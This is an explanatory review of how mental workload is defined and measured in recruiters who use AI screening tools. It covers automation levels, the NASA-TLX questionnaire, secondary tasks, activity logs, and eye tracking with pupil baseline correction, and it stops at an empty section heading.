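# Mental workload in people who use AI decision support, and whether more support reduces recruiters' effort

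## What mental workload is and how AI can take over part of a recruiter's task

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. According to *Dual Frequency Head Maps*, a paper on measuring workload from brain activity, the idea dates from the 1940s and was first meant to improve systems in which people and machines work together. Much of the research since then has concerned pilots, drivers and control-room staff, but it now also covers people who make decisions with AI support, such as recruiters. Recruiting software can search for candidates, summarise and score résumés, and sometimes reject applicants. Even when it does part of the job, it may not reduce the recruiter's mental work, because someone has to check its output. A recruiter who does think less may be saving effort or missing mistakes.

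*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), an interview study with 22 recruiting professionals in the United States, divides recruitment into five stages: designing the job, sourcing candidates, screening them, interviewing and making an offer. Screening means comparing application materials with the requirements of the position and the needs of the organisation, and is often the stage with the most material to review. In its *Key findings* on automated recruitment, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles.

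To assess a single résumé, a recruiter generally opens the application and finds the relevant facts, such as employers, dates and qualifications. She checks them against the requirements, judges how well the person fits, and usually compares that judgement with her memory of earlier applicants. Then she decides, records the decision and tells the candidate or a colleague.

### The same résumés, screened three ways

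Suppose that this recruiter has 100 résumés for an accounting post and one afternoon to choose ten people to interview. Without AI support, she reads all 100 and keeps track of how they compare in her head or in notes. With a ranked list, she receives the same résumés in order of estimated fit. She can read from the top and stop at ten, or read everything and use the ranking as a second opinion. With a recommendation, each résumé arrives marked "accept" or "reject". She can agree with a click, or she can read every résumé herself and then also work out why some recommendations differ from her own judgment.

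In everyday speech, "workload" can mean four different things. Task demand is what the task requires no matter who does it, such as filling ten places from 100 résumés in one afternoon. Mental workload is how much of a particular recruiter's capacity the task takes up. Effort is the mental work she chooses to put in. Time spent is how long the task takes her.

Demand, workload, effort and time can each change while the others stay the same or move in the opposite direction. If a colleague who does not know the accounting qualifications takes over the pile of résumés, the demand is the same but the workload is higher. If the recruiter suspects that the manager already has someone in mind, her effort may fall although the pile has not shrunk. *Human Mental Workload* (Longo, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) includes a theory of this in its survey of the field. According to motivational intensity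 theory, people stop trying at lower levels of difficulty when success matters little to them. Time spent can overstate or understate workload. If the employer allows two days instead of an afternoon, the recruiter may spend more hours on the résumés but feel less load in each hour. If the AI's recommendations cut her afternoon to an hour, she may spend that whole hour on difficult cases.

Hiring research often uses "workload" to mean only hours. In *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-led interviews as an early screen, "recruiter workload" falls from about 160 to 82 hours. The calculation assumes that recruiters examine 200 applications at a time and stop once they have filled 35 places for an interview with the hiring manager. The AI interview raised the share of candidates who passed the first round from 34 to 54 percent, so recruiters needed to see fewer people. The time saving is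 large, but recruiters could be thinking harder or less hard in each of the remaining 82 hours. Candidates also took on some of the demand, spending roughly 53 hours in AI interviews for each recruiter hour saved.

### Definitions of mental workload

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of mental workload. Longo and colleagues compared 68 definitions and concluded that none is universally accepted. They attribute this partly to writers using the same term for the demands on a person, the effort of meeting those demands and the consequences of trying. *Examining Mental Workload Relating to Digital Health Technologies in Health Care*, a systematic review, distinguishes two approaches. Some researchers treat workload as an external quantity, the amount of work to finish in a given time, while others treat it as something that arises between a task and a person. The international standard,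 ISO 10075-1, avoids the ambiguity by using two terms. According to *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, the standard uses "mental stress" for all the outside influences on a person, without implying that they are harmful, and "mental strain" for their immediate effect on that person.

What most of the definitions share is the idea of limited capacity. People can attend to, remember and reason about only so much at once, and a task uses some of that. One common version expresses workload as a fraction:

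mental workload = capacity the task requires ÷ capacity the person has available

One definition of mental workload is the attention a task demands divided by the attention a person has available. If comparing a résumé with the requirements takes 30 units of attention from an experienced recruiter and 60 from a novice, and each has 100 available, their workloads are 0.3 and 0.6. Other definitions use the difference between the two quantities instead of their ratio. The units are hypothetical because researchers can't measure mental capacity directly. They infer workload from questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX, from performance, or from physical signs such as pupil size. Longo and colleagues point out that most of the formulas leave out overload, which occurs when a task demands more attention than the person has. Overload is common enough in screening. An overloaded recruiter has to drop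 something, so she may skim, skip the later résumés or defer to the ranking.

Workload also changes from moment to moment and comes in different kinds. In *Assessing Perceptual Load and Cognitive Load by Fixation-Related Information of Eye Movements*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) distinguish perceptual load, which grows with the number of things a person must take in, from cognitive load, which grows with the reasoning those things require. A screening dashboard with scores, colours and highlighted phrases could plausibly add to perceptual load while removing some of the reasoning.

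*Modeling Cognitive Load as a Self-Supervised Brain Rate with Electroencephalography* reproduces Longo and colleagues' definition of mental workload, which begins with "the degree of activation of a finite pool of resources, limited in capacity". The definition also includes time, the surroundings, the person's characteristics, and the effort and attention the person devotes to the task. Including effort is a problem for AI support, though harmless for most purposes, because a recruiter whose task has become easier and a recruiter who has stopped trying may both have a low workload. An employer would want the first result and worry about the second, and a single workload score might not distinguish them.

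### Four stages at which a machine can help

"Using AI" covers very different divisions of labour. The usual way to sort them comes from research on aviation and industrial control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages, each of which a machine can perform to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Gathering information.** The system finds and sorts the raw material. At a low level it highlights part of a résumé; at a high level it filters, so that some applications never reach the screen.
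- **Analysing information.** The system draws inferences from the material. A high level of support at this stage combines many facts into one value, as a fit score does.
- **Choosing.** The system proposes or selects an option, for example to reject a candidate.
- **Acting.** The system carries out the choice by sending the rejection or booking the interview.

Parasuraman and colleagues rate the level of support in choosing and acting on a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts on its own, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterwards. A system can have a different level of automation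 in each of the four stages, so it may filter heavily but recommend nothing.

Common hiring tools fit the scheme as follows.

| Tool | Stage | What the system does | What it leaves to the recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search filter over a candidate database | Gathering | Selects which profiles appear | Reading, comparing and choosing |
| Summary of a résumé or interview | Gathering and analysing | Picks out and condenses facts | Judging fit, and noticing what the summary omits |
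| Match percentage or fit score | Analysing | Turns many facts into one number | Choosing, and deciding how much the number counts |
| Ranked list, or red, amber and green ratings | Analysing, close to choosing | Puts candidates in order or in groups | Deciding whom to read about |
| Accept-or-reject recommendation | Choosing | Suggests one option for each candidate | Agreeing or overruling |
| Agent that screens applicants and approves some | Choosing, sometimes acting | Selects candidates with little human input | Supervising, and handling exceptions |
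| Yes-or-no eligibility question | Acting, by a fixed rule | Removes people without, say, the right to work | Setting the rule |

Surati and colleagues examined the software their interviewees mentioned and similar products, and found AI functions in every stage of recruitment except the final offer. The most common function was database filtering, which predates ChatGPT.

A tool's place in the table depends partly on how the recruiter uses it. The ICO took evidence from more than 30 employers for its report *Recruitment rewired*, and most of them regarded their tools as support for human decisions. The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* has a case study of a hiring manager whose tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but in practice looks first at the green candidates, perhaps at some amber ones, and glances at the red ones before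 rejecting them. The tool only analyses candidates, but in effect it also makes the choice for the red ones, and the ICO classes those rejections as solely automated. The same chapter describes a recruiter with a similar ranking tool who reads every candidate's score, profile and answers and consults other material such as CVs before deciding, which the ICO accepts as human involvement. This recruiter may do hours more reading and much more mental work than the hiring manager, although their tools are nearly the same.

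Something similar happens further up the scale. One recruiter in *Resume-ing Control* uses an agent that approves about 15 percent of applicants, and said she could move those people on to interview "almost blindly". She still formally approves them, which is level 5, but approval without looking at the candidate is hard to distinguish from level 7.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to guide designers in deciding what to automate, with mental workload as one of the main criteria. They warned that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. The model has been less successful as a source of predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human work with automation, agree with a critic that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ from what happens in practice. The scale is useful for describing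 what a hiring tool does, but researchers still have to measure how hard the recruiter thinks when using it.

### The level of support and the quality of the advice

The level of AI support is how much of the task the system does, and AI quality is how often its advice is right. One system may recommend a decision on every candidate and be wrong about a third of them, while another may only rank candidates but do it very well. Some experiments hold quality fixed and compare a ranking with a recommendation. Others give everyone a recommendation and vary its accuracy. An employer considering a move from rankings to recommendations learns little from the second kind, although readers often take both as tests of "more AI".

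The quality of a system's recommendations affects a recruiter's effort even when the level of support stays the same. Verification, which means checking the system's output against the evidence before accepting it, is useful only when there is an error to find. Suppose that checking a recommendation takes three minutes and always exposes any mistake. Checking the recommendations for 100 résumés then takes 300 minutes. If the system is right 70 percent of the time, the recruiter finds 30 errors, or one for every ten minutes of checking. If it is right 95 percent of the time, she finds five, or one per hour. She might reasonably check less in the second case, although the level of support is the same. Outside the laboratory, quality and level of support tend to change together, since a new version of a product may be more accurate and also do more. A before-and-after comparison then cannot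 separate their effects.

Checking less becomes over-reliance when a person accepts advice that she could have found to be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs it with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. Many over-reliance errors come from automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's advice as a substitute for looking at the evidence. This bias can lead people to follow a bad recommendation or to miss a problem that the system failed to flag. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, reports it in experts as well as novices. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use the term more broadly, for the general tendency to over-rely.

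### Three possible effects on workload

More support could lower a recruiter's workload if the system takes over a step, such as finding the qualifications in a résumé, and no equally demanding mental work replaces it. Even then, it is unclear whether she has dropped work that the decision did not require of her or stopped looking at evidence that she needed to consider.

AI support could also move the workload to other activities. A recruiter may read fewer résumés but have to focus on writing instructions, comparing scores with documents and judging whether a polished application describes a real person. A researcher who measured only the reading would record a drop in workload that the recruiter might not notice.

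AI support could also increase mental workload. A recruiter who still forms her own opinion of every candidate must also reconcile it with the system's, and operating the tool takes thought too. One of the junior recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed complained that in the time she spent typing a two-paragraph request to ChatGPT, she could have read the material and worked out the answer herself.

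## Measuring workload by questionnaire, performance and time

When the junior recruiter said she would rather have read the material than explained it to ChatGPT, she was informally rating her own workload. Researchers can collect such ratings more systematically with a questionnaire. They can also test how much capacity a person has left for a second task, or log how long the person takes and what they open. These methods measure different things, and their results sometimes conflict.

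### The NASA-TLX

The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which was created in the 1980s, originally for aviation. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland used ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments to develop its six scales. The questionnaire is now used far beyond aviation. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that it appeared in nearly 10 percent of the 2024 papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

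After a task, the person marks a point on each of six lines, which researchers convert to a number from 0 to 100:

- Mental demand: how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required.
- Physical demand: how much physical activity it required.
- Temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt.
- Performance: how successful the person thinks she was, and how satisfied she is with the result.
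- Effort: how hard she had to work, mentally and physically, to perform as she did.
- Frustration: how insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed she felt.

Five of the lines run from low to high. The performance line runs from good to poor, so a high number there means the person thinks she did badly. NASA warns participants in its instructions that this order has confused people.

The person also compares the scales in pairs. There are 15 possible pairs, such as effort and frustration, and in each she picks the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times she picks a scale is its weight, which can range from 0 to 5, and the six weights always add up to 15. The overall score is a weighted average:

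overall workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

The weights account for differences in what people mean by "workload" and in what makes tasks hard. They are separate from the ratings because a factor such as time pressure may be the main source of load in a task even on a day when there is little of it.

Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings, called the Raw TLX. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 29 studies comparing the two versions. Some found the unweighted score more sensitive, some less, and some equally sensitive, and she concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, regard the weighting as obsolete. They object that a person who chooses consistently will always give her top scale a third of the total weight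 and her bottom scale none, whatever their real importance. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) defends the comparisons because the choices show what made a task demanding for each person.

### A worked example

Suppose the recruiter with 100 résumés rates an afternoon of screening without AI support, then a similar afternoon with it. The numbers are invented.

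| Scale | Weight | Rating without AI | Rating with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 80 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Temporal demand | 4 | 70 | 70 |
| Performance | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Effort | 3 | 60 | 40 |
| Frustration | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| **Weighted score** | | **64** | **51.3** |
| **Unweighted score** | | **47.5** | **42.5** |

Without AI, the weighted score is (5×80 + 0×5 + 4×70 + 2×30 + 3×60 + 1×40) ÷ 15 = 960 ÷ 15 = 64. The unweighted score is 285 ÷ 6 = 47.5, which is lower partly because physical demand, which hardly matters in desk work, has a sixth of the weight. With AI, the weighted score is 770 ÷ 15 = 51.3 and the unweighted score is 255 ÷ 6 = 42.5.

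Both totals fall, so a researcher who published only the totals would report that AI support reduced workload, without showing that the recruiter's frustration had risen by half. In the weighted score, lower mental demand subtracts 10 points and lower effort subtracts 4, while higher frustration adds only 1.3.

A colleague might give the same ratings but find frustration the most important source of load and mental demand one of the least. If she gave frustration a weight of 5 and mental demand a weight of 1, instead of 1 and 5, her weighted score would rise from 53.3 to 54. Her unweighted scores, like the first recruiter's, would still show a saving.

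The timing of the weighting therefore matters. NASA's manual allows one set of weights for several versions of a task if the sources of load stay much the same, but calls for a new set when the task is distinctly different. A recruiter who used to read résumés and now checks recommendations may well have a different task. If she had given frustration a low weight before, reusing her old weights would treat it as a minor factor even if it had become the main one.

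*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) gives a real example of an average that conceals differences on individual items. Its participants predicted how demanding a task would be with AI, and the researchers compared these predictions with ratings of the actual work on five NASA-TLX items. The averages across the five items did not differ significantly, but on three of them, including mental demand, people had expected the work to be easier than it was.

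Hart considers the separate scales one of the questionnaire's strengths because they can help a designer find the source of a problem. Babaei and colleagues are more wary of them, arguing that the overall score is the measure of workload and that mental demand alone describes the task rather than its effect on the person. In hiring research, it seems best to publish both the overall score, which is easier to compare, and the separate ratings, which show what changed.

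A drop in total score from 64 to 51.3 does not necessarily mean 20 percent less workload. Babaei and colleagues explain that equal steps on the scale may not correspond to equal steps in workload. They also cite two samples of people who had nothing to do but wait and still scored 12 and 14.8. Hart thought researchers were a long way from finding a score above which workload is too high.

### How well people can rate their own workload

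NASA-TLX scores usually reflect large differences in demand. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reviews experiments with a set of computer tasks modelled on a pilot's work. Across 19 articles, the mean score was 25.3 for the easy versions and 62.8 for the hard ones.

Babaei and colleagues got a much worse result in an online experiment with usable data from 98 people. Participants typed sentences with a single key, pressing it when a moving highlight reached the right group of letters. The highlight moved once a second in the easy version and twice a second in the hard version. People with the hard version needed 11.81 highlight steps per character, compared with 5.64 in the easy group. Yet they rated their workload at 48 on average, against 52 in the easy group, a difference that was not significant.

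The experiment may be less damaging than it looks. At two steps a second, 11.81 steps take about 5.9 seconds, while 5.64 steps at one a second take about 5.6 seconds. Both groups therefore typed at nearly the same speed, and the hard version may not have felt much harder. Each participant also used the keyboard at only one speed and had nothing to compare it with. The same problem would arise in a hiring experiment that gave each recruiter only one level of AI support. Very easy tasks can also leave little room for a difference to appear, as in *Investigating the Impact of Augmented Reality Instruction Modes*, a study of factory wiring in which all three groups gave low ratings.

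People usually fill in the NASA-TLX after they finish, so they have to remember the work and sum it up. NASA's manual reports that little information was lost when people in simulator studies gave their ratings later, but they rated while watching a replay of the task, which recruiters seldom get. *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* acknowledges that its ratings, which participants gave at the end, may have mixed task demand with fatigue and frustration and missed changes between stages. If AI support removes 70 easy résumés and leaves 30 difficult ones, the recruiter's total work falls while the average load per résumé rises, and a single rating at the end of the afternoon could reflect either change.

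People's beliefs about how well they did also affect the score, because performance is one of the six scales. If AI support makes the recruiter in the example more confident, and her performance rating improves from 30 to 10, her weighted score drops by another 2.7 points although she is thinking as hard as before. These beliefs can also affect the other ratings indirectly. Babaei and colleagues write that high workload can harm performance, and that a sense of failure can make the work seem heavier. A recruiter who wrongly trusts a system's advice could therefore report a low workload partly because she does not know about her mistakes.

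However, AI does not necessarily make self-ratings less accurate. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) compared programmers' ratings with their objective performance, with and without AI. The relationship changed for only one scale, physical demand. Whether or not they had AI, programmers who rated their performance as better did perform better, and those who reported more effort performed worse. Recruiters' ratings of their own performance may be less reliable, because programmers can often run their code to see whether it works, while recruiters may wait months to find out whether they chose well.

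The NASA-TLX has separate scales for mental demand and effort. The distinction matters here because a recruiter's effort can fall when the demands of the task do not. But when Babaei and colleagues analysed the NASA-TLX together with a second questionnaire, those two scales overlapped more with the rest than any of the other 21 did. People may not separate what a task required from how hard they tried.

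### Performance and the secondary-task method

A researcher can avoid self-ratings by measuring how well people do the task, but good performance does not imply low workload. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* notes that people can maintain their performance under a heavier load by trying harder or changing strategy. AI support further complicates the measurement because the final decisions are partly the system's. A recruiter who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right 90 percent of the time will also be right 90 percent of the time, even without reading anything.

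The secondary-task method tries to measure the mental capacity left over from the main task. While the recruiter screens résumés, she also presses a pedal whenever she hears a tone. Suppose she takes 0.3 seconds to respond when she is doing nothing else, 0.6 seconds when screening without AI and 0.45 seconds when screening with it. If she gives the résumés the same priority throughout, her faster responses with AI suggest that the support has freed some capacity. Because the measurements are taken throughout the afternoon, they can also show when the load was high, unlike a rating given at the end.

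Some experiments instead make the second task demanding enough to use up people's mental capacity, for example by having them remember a number, and check whether they do worse on the main task.

The method depends heavily on the choice of second task. If the task is too easy, people may do it automatically. *A Clinical Paradigm for Listening Effort Assessment in Middle-Aged Listeners* cites research in which pressing a button on seeing a red rectangle showed little or no change in listening effort, while a task that required judging the meaning of words was more sensitive. A second task that is too hard disrupts the work the researcher wants to study. The choice also depends on which capacities the two tasks share. Responding to a tone leaves the recruiter's eyes free for reading, but may therefore be less sensitive to the visual part of her load.

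Esmaeili Bijarsari (2021), in *A Current View on Dual-Task Paradigms and Their Limitations*, found that researchers typically design a new second task for each study and seldom explain or validate the choice, which makes results hard to compare across studies. She also notes that people perform better with practice at doing two things at once, and recruiters who answer messages all day may have had plenty. Even a well-chosen second task measures only spare capacity, which recruiters may have because AI has made the résumés easier to judge or because they have stopped reading them.

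### Time, clicks and documents opened

Software can record what people do without interrupting them. In *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (2026), the web pages logged how long participants took to form their initial, second and final opinions, how long they spent on each piece of information and how often they clicked. Researchers can use similar measures to study hiring, and one experiment recorded the time 181 recruiters spent per résumé.

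Logs are best at showing what a person cannot have done. A recruiter who never opened a candidate's résumé did not check the recommendation against it, and one who had it open for two seconds did not read it closely. But a long time with the résumé open does not prove that she read it, because she may have opened it out of habit or left it on the screen while she took a phone call.

Long decision times are particularly hard to interpret. According to Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*, people may spend a long time on part of an interface because it is too demanding or because it fails to hold their attention. Clicks and mouse movements are also ambiguous, because under load they tend to decrease when the task does not need them and may increase when it does. If a recruiter must click to see the evidence behind a score, more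 clicks could mean that the recruiter is checking more of the evidence or that the screen is badly designed.

The time people spend with AI also covers different activities. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) notes that some participants may have used AI only to double-check an answer, while others may have prompted it out of curiosity and ignored the response. Their times would not measure the same activity. A study's rules can also affect times. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people took notably longer with AI that explained its output than with AI that did not. The researchers attribute this partly to the work of interpreting explanations and partly to their requirement that participants engage with explanations they could have skipped at work.

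### When the measures disagree

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) compared how clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics assessed patients with and without an AI system. Clinicians rated their workload significantly lower on the NASA-TLX when they used the system (p = 0.023). But senior clinicians spent extra time verifying and criticising its output, which the researchers describe as added work. Both results can be correct, because the AI spared clinicians the tedious job of gathering data, and they may have found the extra minutes of checking less taxing. A hospital that measured only time would have concluded that AI made work harder for its senior staff.

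Different workload questionnaires can also give different results. In the typing experiment, Babaei and colleagues also gave participants the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, whose 17 items cover demands on capacities such as short-term memory. Its total score had a correlation of only 0.23 with the NASA-TLX total, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. That is low for two measures of the same thing, though some of the mismatch may come from the Multiple Resources Questionnaire's items on recognising faces and judging tone of voice, which have little to do with typing. NASA-TLX scores were also only weakly related to typing performance, with a correlation of −0.23.

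Studies that compare questionnaires with brain activity are often too small to be conclusive. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) tested a system that helps people write prompts. All four participants reported less workload with it, and brain recordings also showed a reduction for three of them. Participants with larger reductions in the recordings tended to report smaller ones in the questionnaire (r = −0.82), but with four participants this could easily be chance (p = 0.18).

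Darejeh and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from 87 studies of software interfaces, in which questionnaires, performance and physical measures generally agreed. But they counted measures as agreeing if the trends were similar, and few of the studies reported formal validity figures. Two measures can both show that a bad interface is harder than a good one and still rank individual users quite differently. That level of agreement might be enough for an employer who wants to know whether a new tool reduces the average load, but it would not be enough for deciding which recruiters are overloaded.

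Combining the measures helps most when each covers something the others miss. Suppose a recruiter with AI support reports less mental demand and responds faster to the tone. If she still opens all 100 résumés and decides as well as before, she has probably saved effort. If she opens only 40, her rating and response times could be the same, but she has judged 60 people without looking at their résumés.

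### How often researchers check their measures

Many studies do not show that their measurements are trustworthy. *Examining Mental Workload Relating to Digital Health Technologies in Health Care*, the systematic review discussed earlier, covers 25 studies of doctors, nurses and students who used systems such as electronic records and decision support. Thirteen of the studies used the NASA-TLX or an adapted form of it. Seventeen reported no quality criteria for their measures, though some referred to reliability scores from previous research. Thirteen did not define workload.

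Five studies reported Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability that shows how closely the items of a questionnaire vary together. Their values were between 0.7 and 0.9, which researchers generally consider acceptable or good. However, a questionnaire can be consistent without measuring what it is supposed to measure. In the typing experiment, the NASA-TLX had an alpha of 0.74 but did not distinguish the hard task from the easy one.

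CHI papers also often omit which version of the NASA-TLX they used. Of the 75 papers that Babaei and colleagues examined in detail, 14 reported using the unweighted version and two the weighted one. Most of the rest did not give enough information to tell. The same ratings can produce a score of 64 or 47.5 depending on the version, so readers cannot safely compare totals from such papers.

Physical measures need these checks too. The health review included five studies that used eye tracking, and none reported any quality criteria for it.

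## Measuring workload with eye tracking

An eye tracker can record a recruiter's eyes while she reviews all 100 résumés, without stopping her to ask how hard the work is. Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, see this as an advantage over questionnaires because eye tracking provides continuous data without disrupting the mental state that researchers want to study. However, a tracker records only gaze direction, eye movements, blink rate and pupil size, and factors other than workload can change each of these.

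### From camera images to eye movements

A screen-based eye tracker has a camera and an infrared light source, usually below the monitor or inside its frame. In each image, software finds the pupil and the light's reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye turns, the centre of the pupil moves relative to the reflection. The recruiter first looks at a series of dots, often nine, at known places on the screen, and the software uses these dots to convert later eye positions into screen positions.

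The software estimates pupil size from the same images, for example by counting the dark pixels in the pupil or fitting an ellipse to its edge. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025) cautions that this is not a direct measurement, because a pupil of constant size appears smaller in the image when the eye turns away from the camera. It also lists workload studies of air-traffic controllers, drivers and surgeons, and one by Buettner on AI support.

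An eye tracker might sample gaze position 120 times a second. Software sorts these samples into fixations, in which the gaze rests on one spot, and saccades, the fast jumps between them. One common rule classifies any movement above a threshold speed as a saccade. With a threshold of 30 degrees per second, a jump of five degrees in 40 milliseconds counts as a saccade, because its average speed is 125 degrees per second. If the gaze then rests on a job title for a quarter of a second, the 30 samples from that period make up one fixation.

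Studies differ in how they define a fixation. Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, counted a fixation whenever the gaze stayed within one degree for at least 100 milliseconds. Bend, Gödker and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index*, accepted fixations from 70 milliseconds and merged those close together in space and time. These settings affect the number of fixations and their average length, so two studies that report "fixation duration" may not be comparable. According to Hooge and colleagues, many researchers use the manufacturer's defaults without realising they have a choice.

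To find out what a recruiter looked at, researchers draw areas of interest around parts of the screen, such as the résumé, the AI's score and the "accept" button. They can calculate how soon she looked at each area, how long she spent there and how often she went back and forth between the score and the résumé, which is a plausible sign of verification. An area that is too small misses fixations that belong to it, and one that is too large includes glances at its neighbours. Hooge and colleagues recommend large areas when the screen has plenty of empty space, but a crowded recruiting dashboard may not have any.

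Even a well-drawn area of interest shows only where someone looked. Hooge and colleagues describe a study in which four people read a whole novel on a screen and reported when they caught their minds wandering. Readers normally look longer at rare words than at common ones. Just before these readers reported zoning out, their eyes were still moving through the text, but they spent no more time on rare words than on common ones. A recruiter could also spend 30 seconds on a résumé without taking in much of it.

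### Why pupils widen during mental work

One muscle narrows the pupil and another widens it. They respond mainly to light, but also to brain activity involved in arousal and attention. Marquart and de Winter (2015) write in *Workload assessment for mental arithmetic tasks using the task-evoked pupillary response* that a demanding task widens the pupil by up to 0.5 millimetres, compared with about 6 millimetres for changes in lighting.

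Hess and Polt (1964) filmed people's eyes during mental arithmetic and found that their pupils were wider during harder problems. They recorded only one or two images a second, and researchers at the time had to measure the pupil by hand in each image. Kahneman and Beatty (1966) found a similar effect of memory load, with wider pupils when people remembered seven digits than when they remembered three. Beatty (1982) reviewed the evidence on the task-evoked pupillary response, the small widening that follows an increase in mental work, and concluded that the response grows systematically with the load.

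Ahern (1978) and Klingner (2010) found that harder multiplications widened the pupil more. Marquart and de Winter repeated the experiment with 30 people, nearly all male and mostly students. Each person solved 15 easy, 15 medium and 15 hard problems in separate blocks, and the order of the blocks varied between people. The first number appeared for one second, and the second followed after a pause. The person then had ten seconds to calculate before typing the answer. The baseline was the average pupil size in the 0.4 seconds before the first number appeared. The pupil figures below come from nine seconds into the calculation.

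| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to the problem | 80–108 | 126–192 | 221–324 |
| Share of problems solved | 94.7% | 92.9% | 66.4% |
| Pupil diameter | 3.676 mm | 3.781 mm | 4.108 mm |
| Change from baseline | −0.190 mm | −0.136 mm | +0.143 mm |
| NASA-TLX score (unweighted) | 21 | 31 | 49 |

Relative to the baseline, pupils were 0.333 millimetres wider during hard problems than during easy ones. This average difference was almost twice its standard deviation across participants (an effect size of 1.95). The NASA-TLX questionnaire had an effect size of 1.91, so pupil size distinguished the two extremes of difficulty about as well.

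The change in pupil size was less good at separating easy problems from medium ones. It did so at only two of the eight moments that the researchers tested, while the questionnaire distinguished all three levels of difficulty. It also did not show who felt the most loaded. Within each level, its correlations with NASA-TLX scores ranged from −0.22 to 0.29, and none was significant. On this evidence, an employer might use pupil size to compare two screening tools, but not to identify which recruiters are struggling.

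The conditions were also unusually favourable. Participants used a chin rest, kept their eyes on the centre of the screen and tried not to blink. The researchers excluded anyone with glasses or contact lenses, and still had to discard 225 of the 1,350 trials.

Pupil size seems to follow effort as well as task demand. Bend and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which pupils were widest at moderate difficulty and narrower when the task became harder. One experiment used the video game Pong. In the other, NASA-TLX scores kept rising as the pupils narrowed. One explanation is that people stop trying when a task is too hard. Marquart and de Winter looked for signs of this in hard problems that participants got wrong, but the pupils did not narrow early, which suggests that participants kept trying until time ran out.

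Narrower pupils, like a low workload rating, could therefore mean that the task was easier or that the person put in less effort. It is also uncertain whether pupils narrow when effort falls, because *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* cites studies in which the maximum pupil diameter increased when people withdrew effort.

### Baseline correction

Pupil size differs between people and fluctuates from moment to moment in each person, so researchers usually compare pupil size during a task with a baseline. In an invented example, a recruiter's pupil is 3.50 millimetres wide when she looks at a blank screen, 3.78 when she screens résumés unaided and 3.64 when she screens them with AI support.

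Unaided: 3.78 − 3.50 = 0.28 mm, or 8 percent wider than at rest

With AI support: 3.64 − 3.50 = 0.14 mm, or 4 percent wider than at rest

The response is half as large with AI support, but as with NASA-TLX scores, this does not mean her workload is halved.

Researchers can correct pupil size by subtracting the baseline or dividing by it. Mathôt, Fabius and colleagues (2018), in *Safe and sensible preprocessing and baseline correction of pupil-size data*, recommend subtraction, mainly because blinks during the baseline distort its results less. If a recruiter's eyelid is closing during one baseline, the tracker might record 0.10 millimetres instead of 3.50. Subtraction then gives a response of 3.68 millimetres, which is far too large, but division gives a pupil almost 38 times its resting size. Mathôt and colleagues simulated 200 trials and put a blink in the baseline of only two. After division,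 the condition with the smaller pupils appeared to have the larger ones. *PupEyes*, a software package for processing eye-tracking data, subtracts by default. A researcher who wants percentages can average the trials first, then divide by the average baseline.

Subtracting the baseline can also remove part of the effect of workload. In the multiplication experiment, people's pupils were already about 0.10 millimetres wider before the hard problems appeared than before the easy ones, probably because they had not fully recovered from the previous problem. Late in the calculation, pupils were 0.43 millimetres wider for hard problems than for easy ones, but subtracting the baseline reduced this difference to 0.33 millimetres. If a recruiter stays tense between difficult résumés, taking a new baseline before each one would hide some of her workload.

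A single baseline at the start of the afternoon would avoid this problem, but it would not correct for slow drift. Comparing averages is safest when a signal is stationary, meaning its mean and spread stay roughly constant apart from the effect of the task, and pupil size may not be stationary over an afternoon. If it falls steadily by 0.14 millimetres between one o'clock and five, whichever tool the recruiter uses last will seem to need less thought. Researchers can schedule several rest periods, check whether resting pupil size has changed, and have half the recruiters use the AI first. But the work itself may change resting pupil size, in which case correcting for the drift would again remove part of what the researchers want to measure.

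### How a brighter screen can look like a lower workload

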